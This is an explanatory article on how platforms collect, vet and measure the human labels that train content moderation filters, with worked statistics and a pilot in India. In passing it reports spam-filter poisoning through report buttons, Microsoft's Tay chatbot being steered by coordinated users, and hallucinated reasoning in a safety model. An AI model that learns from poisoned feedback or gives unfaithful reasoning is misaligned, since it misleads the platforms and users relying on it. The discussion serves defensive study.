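# Human vetting of the feedback that trains content moderation filters

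## How a content filter learns from human judgements

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service and what happens to posts that break its rules. A few volunteers can do this for a small forum, but a large platform receives far more posts than people could read, so it uses automated systems called filters. These score or sort posts so the platform can remove them, rank them lower, send them to a person or leave them alone. Many platforms turned to automation early in the pandemic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the change should be temporary, but by July 2026 it was calling the change "the new norm".

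Most filters learn from posts that engineers have collected and labelled. A label is an answer such as "violates the hate speech rule", and the person who assigns it is a labeller. A training program adjusts the filter until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. A curator decides which items, labellers, rules and labels enter the training data, a role that one engineer may fill or several teams may share. People also supply signals without meaning to train anything, for instance when they report a post or appeal against a removal. Feedback is any human signal that a platform may use to train or adjust a filter.

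A filter trained on wrong answers will repeat them on every similar post. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which publishes training material for trust and safety workers, reports that in March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours because their tweets contained the word "Memphis". The exact cause is unknown, so the case isn't evidence about bad labels, but it illustrates how widely one automated mistake can affect users. Early vetting aims to catch mistakes sooner by having people check the feedback before a filter trains on it, especially when the filter is new.

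### From a post to a label

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which a model first predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team. The prediction is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the platform sets thresholds on that scale. In an example from TSPA, the platform automatically removes anything that scores over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

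The angry post scores 0.87 and joins the queue. According to Meta's November 2024 account of its review system, the post's place there depends on how much harm it could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A reviewer reads the post and decides that it is rude but allowed. That decision settles what happens to the post and also becomes a label, because Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. A new filter may have low confidence about many posts, so people make the final decision on them. After training on thousands of these decisions, the filter becomes more accurate.

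The filter's scores largely determine which posts reviewers see, and therefore which posts get labelled. TSPA warns that a filter biased against some kind of content will send more of it to review, and that the extra labels can then strengthen the bias. Careful, independent reviewers would correct the filter instead. The risk is greatest when reviewers share the filter's bias, or when engineers reuse its output as labels without having anyone check it.

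### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter does at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags.

If 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, 5,000 posts are violations and 995,000 are harmless. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts makes 4,500 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 31%. More than two-thirds of its 14,450 flags are mistakes because harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1.

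Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more violations. If the same filter caught 60% of the violations and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless posts, it would make 3,000 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones. Precision would rise to about 86%, but 2,000 rule-breaking posts would stay up. A platform may therefore want near certainty before it deletes a post automatically, and much less before it asks a person to look. The choice also depends on the number of reviewers, since they would have to read all 14,450 posts flagged at the lower threshold.

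Both measures depend on human labels, but recall is much harder to estimate than precision. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged posts, but to estimate recall they also need to find violations among the unflagged ones, where they are rare. In the first example, the filter missed 500 violations among 985,550 unflagged posts, or about one in 2,000, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those posts at random would expect to find about five. This gives platforms a reason to use reports from users, who come across missed violations without being paid to look for them.

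### Kinds of feedback and how far to trust them

TSPA ranks moderators' decisions as the most reliable source of labels because trained moderators know the policies best. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, its reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system. Even they face cases where the rule gives no clear answer and they have to rely on their own experience to decide.

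Platforms also buy labels from contractors or from crowdsourcing services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These labellers know less about the policy, so the quality of their labels depends a lot on how the buyer sets up the task. *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* (Yan, 2023), a survey of industry practice, describes how the delivery company DoorDash collected tags for menu items. DoorDash asked yes-or-no questions, let people answer "Unsure", and required more labellers to agree on the tags that caused the most disagreement. Judging whether a post is hateful is harder than judging whether a drink contains alcohol, and requiring more labellers to agree does not help if they all misread the rule in the same way.

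User reports are plentiful and inexpensive, but TSPA considers them less reliable than moderators' labels because people have falsely reported harmless users to harass them, and honest users often do not know what the rules forbid. Meta complained that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported posts, many of them minor or plainly within the rules, and that the resulting decisions did little to improve the technology. Reports are therefore more useful for choosing what to check than as labels. According to Yan, LinkedIn trained its harassment model on messages that users had reported and the company had then confirmed as harassment.

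Missing reports cause trouble as well. Around 2007, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail's filter relied heavily on users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Users click only to correct a mistake, and many never click at all. If a new kind of spam reached 10,000 inboxes and 2,000 people reported it, treating silence as approval would label the other 8,000 copies as legitimate mail. The filter would then learn from four wrong labels for every right one, even though every report was accurate. Google used rules of thumb to choose its training messages more carefully, along with learning methods that need only a few labels.

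Votes combine the views of several users. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, six spam flags from users were enough to mark a post as spam and to block or slow down its author. When six people judge independently, some of their errors cancel out, but one person who controls six accounts can also reach the threshold. Stack Exchange later let an automated system cast three flags, which greatly shortened the time to deletion. Because of these automated flags, a new model trained on the outcomes learns partly from an older model's output.

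Appeals come from people whose posts the platform has removed or whose accounts it has punished. A successful appeal is valuable because it identifies a false positive, a harmless post that the filter flagged, and because a person has usually rechecked the decision. TSPA recommends that platforms study trends in appeals for this reason, though it also notes that attackers can flood the process. Appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate because many people never appeal, and people whose rule-breaking posts stayed up have no reason to.

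### Why platforms came to check feedback

Spam filters faced this problem early because anyone with an email account could contribute labels, and spammers later tried to mislead Gmail's filter through its reporting buttons. Putting false or misleading examples into training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning.

A much more public failure came in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was repeating users' racial and political provocations and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a small group of users, who he said had coordinated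 an attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

The Tay episode is weak evidence about how training data goes wrong, because Tay was a chatbot, not a filter, and a program can repeat a phrase without having learned anything from it. The episode did show a large audience that a company could invite the public to shape a system's behaviour, expect some abuse, and still lose control of the result within a day.

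### Where people can vet

People can intervene at four points: choosing and labeling the first examples, screening contributors, auditing incoming feedback, and testing a new filter before release.

The first examples need particular care because engineers often multiply them. DoorDash generated altered copies of its labelled menu items and trained on 100 synthetic labels for each real one, so a wrong label at the start could carry over into many copies. DoorDash also added similar items straight to the training data. Airbnb was more cautious when it sorted its listings into categories. For each listing a person had confirmed, it found the ten most similar and sent those to people to confirm too.

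A platform can screen contributors with a golden set, a small collection of examples with carefully checked labels. DoorDash mixed such examples into the work of new labellers to measure their precision before relying on them. Platforms can also audit feedback after it arrives. LinkedIn's confirmation of harassment reports is one form of auditing, and another is to collect several labels for the same item and take the majority answer.

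Testing a filter after training can stop a bad one from reaching users, though it cannot keep bad feedback out of the training data. TSPA advises platforms to test a system on curated examples, and to invent some where there are too few past cases. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently beats current methods. Any such test depends on the accuracy of its own labels. If the people who labelled the test examples misunderstood the rule in the same way as the people who labelled the training data, the filter will pass the test despite applying the rule wrongly.

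### Trained classifiers and policy-following language models

The filters in these examples are mostly classifiers that learn a rule indirectly, from many labelled cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that these classifiers are never given the written policy. Training can only recover the policy from what the forbidden examples have in common and how they differ from the permitted ones. When the policy changes, the old labels are out of date. Willner (2026), who co-founded a company that sells an alternative, writes in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that relabelling has historically taken weeks or even months.

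The alternative is a language model that receives the policy together with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from December 2025, describes a single prompt containing an instruction, the policy and the content. The model returns a probability that the content violates the policy, and the platform applies a threshold to it. Precision and recall are still calculated the same way, but changing a rule now requires only editing the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe this as "turning an ML task into a policy writing task". Some of the vetting then shifts from the labels to the policy's wording, and Willner concedes that a machine may not be able to apply a standard like "this feels creepy".

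OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own policy-following model. That model is also slow and expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. The speed gap is closing, however. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents a small model that scores messages against a written policy fast enough for live chat.

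Trained classifiers still appear to be more common than language models as content filters. Platforms have used classifiers since around 2016, according to Bernard (*Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, 2025). In October 2026, the Ukrainian technology writer Сизов described them as the systems behind moderation on most social platforms (*Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*), and the Oversight Board called moderation by language model an "emerging practice" (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*). These are observers' descriptions rather than counts, and the balance is changing quickly. Meta said in June 2026 that AI was already doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026).

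A policy-following model also depends on human labels. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts, and tested the released models against a golden set. Other systems look up old decisions each time they make a new one. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes judging each new post by a vote among the most similar cases in a library of labelled past cases, so that moderators can change the outcome by editing the library. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two fast decision models the five most similar earlier cases along with each post. One model generally became better at picking the rule that a post had broken. With the other, the cases often changed how frequently it flagged posts without making it better at telling good from bad. When a system relies on a library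 of past cases, a wrong label can affect the next similar post without any retraining.

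## How people label and check the first training examples

The team building a new filter has to decide which posts to label first. A random sample is the obvious choice, but it contains very few violations. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts anyone can collect, and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. That gave them about 27 examples to cover everything from pornography to threats.

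Random samples contain far fewer examples for any single rule. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation filter that OpenAI built for the text passing through its own models. In random samples of that text, 0.03% was hateful content that threatened or called for violence. At that rate, a team would have to read about 3.3 million texts to find 1,000 examples.

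### Looking for violations on purpose

Researchers have mostly collected hate speech by using lists of slurs and other telling words. In *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023) object that datasets built this way miss much of the variety of real hate, which people often disguise in neutral language. Other methods can also skew a sample. HASOC, a yearly competition in detecting hateful and offensive posts, used a new sampling method in 2020 that produced a large portion of profane content, according to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021). A filter trained on such a sample may learn to recognise little besides swearing.

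OpenAI used active learning, in which an early version of the filter helps choose what people label next. The filter scored a large random pool of texts, and engineers took some at random, some with high scores and some with scores close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke at least one rule, against 3.4% of a random sample. The share of threatening hate rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, which would cut the number of texts people had to read to find 1,000 examples to about 150,000. Markov and colleagues also trained two filters from the same 6,000 public examples, adding about 2,000 new texts in each of three rounds. The filter that got the actively chosen texts improved more in every category.

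Active learning selects texts to which the current filter gives high or uncertain scores, so a violation unlike anything in the training data will get a low score and be left out. Only the random portion of the sample can catch it. The random portion also preserves the true rate of violations. A filter trained on a sample where 40% of texts break a rule will tend to overestimate the rate of violations in ordinary traffic, and engineers need a random sample to correct its thresholds.

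Harmless examples need as much care as violations. One public dataset that OpenAI used had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful, which is probably why the filter learned to treat the phrase itself as hate. The engineers added 69,000 artificial examples to correct this kind of mistake, including sentences that aimed the same insult at a group of people and at an object such as a blanket. On a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, the filter's score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

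Markov and colleagues also tried adding twice as much machine-written text as they had in their labelled dataset, this time without checking the labels. If a prompt had asked for hateful text, the result was labelled hateful. The extra data made the filter worse. This is fairly direct evidence for early vetting, although Markov and colleagues point out that many studies that found synthetic data useful had started with hardly any labelled examples, so they had less good data to spoil.

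### Writing the guide

Labellers follow a guide to applying the platform's policy. These policies have become very long. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's, and doubt that human moderators can apply so much detail to every post.

A labelling guide can be prescriptive or descriptive. A prescriptive guide gives one reading of the rule for everyone to follow, so a labeller who departs from it has made a mistake. A descriptive guide asks labellers for their own view of a post, and their disagreements are part of what the researcher wants to study. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) illustrates the distinction with an experiment on 200 tweets over which earlier labellers had split two to one. A platform enforcing a published rule usually needs a prescriptive guide. Problems arise when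 a team asks for opinions and later treats the answers as applications of a rule.

Even a detailed labelling guide leaves gaps. The Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, published an account of a project in which fact-checkers from four countries sorted online speech into types of extreme speech. An Indian fact-checker asked whether attacks on a right-wing group in the state of Kerala counted as speech against a minority. The group is a numerical minority in Kerala, and communists there often attack it. The answer depends on whether the guide means minorities in the state or in the country, and on whether a political group can be a minority at all. If the guide doesn't cover this, each labeller will decide alone, and the same label will be applied by different rules across the dataset.

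To find gaps in its labelling guide, OpenAI held regular sessions in which outside labellers and its own auditors reviewed posts they disagreed on. The team then added definitions and examples to the guide. It also divided broad categories by severity, separating a call to kill a group from a claim that its members are dishonest. According to Markov and colleagues, finer categories reduced disagreement because fewer posts fell on an unclear boundary.

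A precise labelling guide makes the labels harder to reuse elsewhere. HASOC labels abuse as hate only if it targets a group, and labels threats against an individual as merely offensive. A platform that removes both under one rule would have to relabel the data. OpenAI found public datasets helpful for starting a filter, but warned that they could make the filter worse once the team had enough examples labelled under its own guide.

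### Finding and training labellers

Labellers need to know the language and the local politics as well as the labelling guide. For HASOC's 2020 data, native speakers labelled the Hindi and German tweets, while students in Gujarat who had been educated in English labelled the English ones. The groups met online at least twice for each language to discuss borderline cases.

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes eight labellers who understood Myanmar's society and politics but had mostly not studied hate speech. They worked in four pairs, with both members labelling the same posts, and discussed their disagreements at the end of each cycle. Discussion helps people notice that they have read a rule differently. It can also lead them to adopt the most confident person's view, so agreement after several such meetings is weaker evidence than agreement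 between people who have never spoken.

Some projects measure how well they have trained their labellers. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of Indian WhatsApp groups, two doctoral students labelled 500 posts for "fear speech", which stirs up fear of a community, and discussed their disagreements to make a golden set. Seven undergraduates then labelled 80 of these posts, half of them fear speech, and reviewed their errors with the doctoral students. In a second round of 80, most of the undergraduates recognised at least 70% of the fear speech. A labeller who recognises 70% still misses three cases in ten, which is a good reason to collect more than one label for each post.

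### Checking the work as it comes in

People who pass a training test may later get tired, rush, or stop following the guide closely. Golden-set posts, which DoorDash used to screen new labellers, can also catch these problems when mixed into the queue, because they look like any other post. The team can retrain people who score below a chosen mark, or discard their recent labels.

The choice of check questions affects how well they test labellers. If 3.4% of posts break a rule, a labeller who marks everything as harmless will get 96.6% of randomly chosen checks right. Obvious cases expose labellers who are not reading the posts, but they are a poor test of judgement. Labellers may also recognise checks that are repeated too often.

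OpenAI's audits dealt with the rarity problem directly. For each category, auditors took ten samples that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the filter thought more likely than not to be violations. The first group exposed harmless texts that labellers had wrongly flagged, and the second exposed violations they might have missed. The team then calculated an F1 score, treating the auditors' answers as correct. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number,

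$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and stays low if either is low, so nobody can earn a good score by marking everything harmless.

To find mistakes that still reached the training data, the team split the dataset in two, trained a filter model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged posts where a model's prediction differed from the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged posts, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged posts. The method works well for finding isolated mistakes but poorly for finding errors that most labellers share, because both halves contain those errors and both models learn them.

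### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two labellers is the share of posts to which they give the same label. This can flatter them, since two people who both call most posts harmless will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose labellers A and B judge the same 100 posts:

| | B: violation | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
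| A: violation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, so observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. Each of them calls 30% of posts violations. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "violation" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of posts and "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.58, and

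$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.52.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the labellers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa can be low when violations are rare, even if labellers agree on almost every post. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* gives the example of 100 posts with a single case of hate speech, which one labeller spots and the other misses. They agree on 99 posts, yet their kappa is 0. The effect also appears in less extreme cases. If two labellers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts, making their mistakes independently, their kappa is about 0.72 in a sample where 30% of posts are violations. It falls to about 0.28 where 2.7% are violations, as in the random Bluesky sample, although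 their error rates are the same and their raw agreement is slightly higher.

A kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of posts it was computed from. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for the two people who labelled their 4,000 Bluesky posts, a good result, but only 1,000 of those posts were a random sample. The researchers chose many of the others because Bluesky had already flagged them or because they resembled flagged posts, and about 30% of the whole collection was unsafe.

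A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right, since two labellers who misread the policy in the same way can reach a kappa of 1. Detecting the mistake requires comparing their labels with those of someone outside the group, such as an auditor or the people who wrote the policy.

### Majority votes and soft labels

Sang and Stanton (2021) observe in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* that when labellers disagree, the majority usually overrules the rest. A majority can be more accurate than a single labeller. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five labellers, the figure is 94.2%.

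A team can save money by having two people label each post and calling in a third only when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, and it takes an average of 2.3 labels per post if labellers are right 80% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues used this method, as did HASOC, but HASOC ran short of labellers and had to leave some conflicts unresolved.

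Majority voting depends on errors being independent and on most labellers being right. If a post uses irony that only 40% of labellers understand, a vote of three will be right just 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Sang and Stanton tested 170 labellers and found that their decisions on hate speech varied with traits such as age and personality, so some disagreements are not random errors.

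A soft label preserves disagreement among labellers by recording the share who chose each answer. Suppose ten labellers choose among four actions for a post, and four choose "remove", three "downrank", two "leave" and one "uprank". A vote yields "remove", although six of the ten wanted something else. The soft label is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

Training on soft labels takes only a small change to the loss, the number that the training program tries to make as low as possible. If $p_k$ is the share of labellers who chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the filter gives it, the cross-entropy loss is

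$$L=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 q_k.$$

With a majority label, one $p_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so the loss falls as the filter puts more probability on the majority answer. Suppose seven out of ten people call a post a violation. With the majority label, a filter that answers 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one that answers 0.70 has a loss of 0.51. With the soft label, the filter that answers 0.99 has a loss of 2.00, and the one that answers 0.70 has a loss of 0.88, the lowest possible.

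That minimum is the entropy of the labels,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

which measures how much the labellers disagreed. It is 0 if everyone gave the same answer, 1 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2 if they split evenly between four. The ten people choosing between actions have an entropy of 1.85, close to the maximum. A platform could use high entropy as a reason to send a post to an expert.

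Soft labels suit a descriptive guide better than a prescriptive one. If three people out of ten misread a rule that has one correct answer, a soft label trains the filter to give the wrong answer a 30% probability. Entropy cannot distinguish such mistakes from honest disagreement. Soft labels also need more people per post, since three labellers can only produce shares of 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. With soft labels, a filter score of 0.7 predicts that 70% of labellers would object, so a platform that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 would remove only those that nearly all labellers are predicted to object to.

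### A public training set: the pilot in India

The most developed attempt to build this kind of disagreement into moderation comes from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international group of governments and experts. Under its proposal, companies would no longer control the training set. In each region, a representative sample of the public would label one collection of posts, and every platform operating there would train its filters on it. GPAI published its first results in November 2023, and *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* presents them as a proof of concept. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) set out the full argument and report a second year of work.

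The argument for a shared dataset starts with training labels, which determine what a filter treats as hate speech in practice and which companies keep private. Two platforms could publish similar policies and enforce different ones without outsiders knowing. Separate datasets also waste effort, especially in regions where labelled posts are scarce. With a shared dataset, an independent body could keep some posts out of training and test every company's filter on them. Companies currently publish a "proactive detection rate", the share of the violations they acted on that they found before users reported them, which doesn't account for the violations they never found.

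The pilot tested the idea on political hate speech in India. In the first year, ten labellers worked on 607 tweets from the 2019 national election and 400 from state elections in 2022. For each tweet, they chose whether a platform should remove it, downrank it so that fewer people see it, leave it alone, or uprank it. They did not label whether it was hateful. The designers wanted every label to include a judgement about free speech as well as harm. The drawback is that two people may agree that a tweet is hateful and still choose different actions, and the labels won't show whether they disagreed about the tweet's hatefulness or only about what to do with it.

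The filter would learn how much the labellers' answers varied, and a platform could be more lenient where they disagreed, so that political debate could continue. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that the law overrides the public's labels when it requires removal, and that the method would not suit every kind of harmful content. They compare the labellers to jurors, who decide particular cases that the written law describes only in general terms.

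In 2024, 17 people labelled another 333 tweets, with at least 11 labels for each. Most labellers set aside 15 tweets as unclassifiable. Labellers agreed unanimously on only 39 of the remaining 318. They disagreed to the highest degree on 109, which on a scale of four actions implies that at least one person wanted the tweet removed and another wanted it promoted. Memes divided people even more. Twenty labellers agreed unanimously on 27 of 346 memes and disagreed to the highest degree on 207.

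These counts may overstate disagreement, because a single unusual answer is enough to put a tweet in the top group. If 16 people chose "remove" and one chose "uprank", the entropy would be only 0.32. But the tweets with the widest range of answers also had the highest entropies, and Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that moderate to high disagreement was common.

#### Ranking tweets by comparing pairs

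"Downrank" does not say how far to push a tweet down. People are poor at placing items directly on a numerical scale, so the project planned to show them two tweets and ask which was more hateful. It ran this test in 2024 with 25 labellers. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by giving each tweet $i$ a positive strength $\theta_i$, here its hatefulness, and assuming that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

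If one tweet has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the model expects 75% of people to call the first more hateful. A program works backwards from the choices to the strengths that make them most likely. If $n_{ij}$ people picked $i$ over $j$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i\ne j} n_{ij}\left[\log\theta_i-\log(\theta_i+\theta_j)\right].$$

Taking the logarithm of each strength and rescaling the results gives a continuous score.

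The labellers compared all 45 possible pairs from a group of ten tweets, plus 245 random pairs from the rest of the collection. To check the scores, the researchers compared them with the actions that people had chosen earlier. The rank correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.64 for the group of ten and almost zero (0.02) for the random pairs.

The failure occurred because most tweets in the random pairs appeared in only one or a few comparisons. If 25 people compare tweet A with tweet B, their answers give the model a lot of information about the difference between the two, but none about whether both are mild or both are vicious. Adding more labellers to the same pair would not help. The researchers suggest giving each labeller different pairs, which would link more tweets through comparisons but reveal less about how much labellers disagree on any one pair.

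A Bayesian version of the model, which starts from the actions people had already chosen and adjusts them using the comparisons, reached a correlation of 0.92. This is not independent support because, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge, the model was largely returning the answers it started with.

#### How far the pilot supports the proposal

The team also trained three language models on HASOC's data and then on its own tweets. The best model reached an F1 of 0.77 when choosing among the four actions, and 0.85 when separating "remove" and "downrank" from the other two. The results are encouraging for so little data, though the test set was a fifth of a small collection. They do not show whether soft labels are worth the effort, because the scores measure agreement with a single answer and the study did not compare soft-label training with majority-label training.

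The 17 people who labelled tweets for the pilot in 2024 were not representative of the public. Ten came from West Bengal, five were women, and all listed a university qualification or course. The researchers describe the work as a trial of tools and methods and want a larger study.

The labellers were kept anonymous. Anonymity would matter much more in a working scheme, where a political party that knew who the labellers were could lobby or threaten them. The held-back test posts would need protection too, since a company that had seen them could train on the answers. Propagandists could also study the labelled examples to learn what they can get away with. But the proposal's main criticism of companies is that outsiders can't inspect their training data, and keeping a public dataset secret would bring back some of that problem unless an independent auditor had access. A shared dataset would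 also spread the same mistakes to every platform at once, whereas separate datasets have different mistakes.

### Vetted examples for a model that reads the policy

When a language model reads the policy itself, people use vetted examples mainly to check whether it interprets the policy as the writers intended. The examples no longer have to teach the rule, so inconsistencies between labellers, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) identifies as a weakness of the older method, do less damage.

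OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* described the basic procedure in 2023. Policy experts label a small "golden set" of posts, and the model labels the same posts from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then examine each difference. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that a mistake by the model can mean the policy is too vague, in which case the experts can rewrite it and test again. OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours. A difference may also mean that the model misread a clear rule or that the expert chose the wrong label, so someone still has to decide what to change.

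Chakrabarti and colleagues, who trained the small policy-reading model CoPE, looked for vague policy wording using far fewer human labels. They wrote a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning, and used an AI labelling tool to apply both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts where the two labels differed, then corrected the labels and revised the policy. They repeated the cycle until the F1 between the two sets of labels passed 0.9. The method has the same weakness as kappa, because nobody reads a post if both versions lead the tool to the same wrong label.

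The wording of a policy can make a large difference to how models label posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models four versions of Bluesky's policy, from bare definitions to the full text with detailed rules and exceptions. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The sample held only about 27 unsafe posts, so changing the model's answers on two or three of them would change recall by around ten points. The researchers also based the correct answers on their own reading of the policy, which Bluesky's moderators might dispute.

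In the same study, the researchers also gave the models past decisions instead of the written policy. The best version did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but it cost about three times as much on the commercial models and ran more than six times slower on the open ones. The researchers also asked two models which rules they had used. The models cited similar rules when they agreed on a verdict and quite different ones when they disagreed. Policy writers could use these differences to find passages that need work, such as a definition of rudeness that one model applied while the other applied its exceptions.

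Model developers now publish advice on writing policies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools group ROOST, covers how to phrase a policy and how long to make it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the model also shows its reasoning, so a policy writer can see where it may have gone wrong. That reasoning needs checking too, because OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the problems observed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got only 46.3% right on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 43.2%.

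A team that keeps rewriting a policy until the model gets every golden example right has fitted the wording to those examples. To learn how the policy will do on new posts, the team needs to test it on other vetted posts that it didn't use in the rewriting. Chakrabarti and colleagues held back both posts and policy versions for this reason. Teams also need labels to set thresholds. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, engineers choose the threshold by checking precision and recall on a validation set.

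Labels affect decisions more directly in systems that look up past cases. *Case as Judge*, from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, tested a library of 40,000 cases on posts that set men and women against each other. In its dataset of 50,000 posts, one policy change altered the correct label for 10,000. After such a change, curators have to relabel the affected cases or, if the policy change is simple enough, adjust how labels translate into decisions. Each case also has its own threshold for how closely a new post must resemble it before the case gets a vote, and the developers set these thresholds using another collection of labelled posts. A new post that is not close enough to any case goes to a person.

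## How curators' views end up in the filter

Suppose a town's online forum bans "attacks on people because of their religion", and someone posts: "The church runs this town. Time to shut it down." To train a filter, the forum's owners ask five people on Monday and another five on Tuesday whether the post breaks the rule. On Monday, four say yes because closing the church would hurt its members, but on Tuesday, four say no because the post criticises a powerful local institution and insults nobody. Both readings are reasonable, since the rule doesn't specify whether an attack on a church is an attack on its members.

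A majority vote turns these answers into opposite labels and discards the one dissenting answer on each panel. If each panel then labels several hundred posts about religion, the filters trained on those labels will also score posts that nobody labelled differently. For example, neither panel discussed temples or taxes, but if somebody writes "That temple is a tax dodge and the council should close it", the Monday filter might score the post 0.85 and send it to a moderator, while the Tuesday filter might score it 0.15 and leave it up.

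The owners influenced this result before anyone voted. If they had collected posts by searching for slurs, neither panel would have seen the temple post. If the rule had said "people or places of worship", the Tuesday panel would probably have agreed with Monday's. The owners also chose the panels and a majority vote over a soft label. How each filter then treated the post depended on what the training program had learned from the labels, which the owners could find out only by testing.

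### Choosing the posts and wording the rule

Searching for particular words is an easy way to find violations, but it also determines which speakers a filter's training data represents mainly by their rudest posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech filters. The smaller one came from a Twitter search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. Crowd workers labelled 77% of its 24,783 tweets offensive, 6% hateful and 17% neither. Words that outsiders use as slurs can be friendly in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Such a search can therefore bring in many tweets in the dialect while missing most of its everyday uses.

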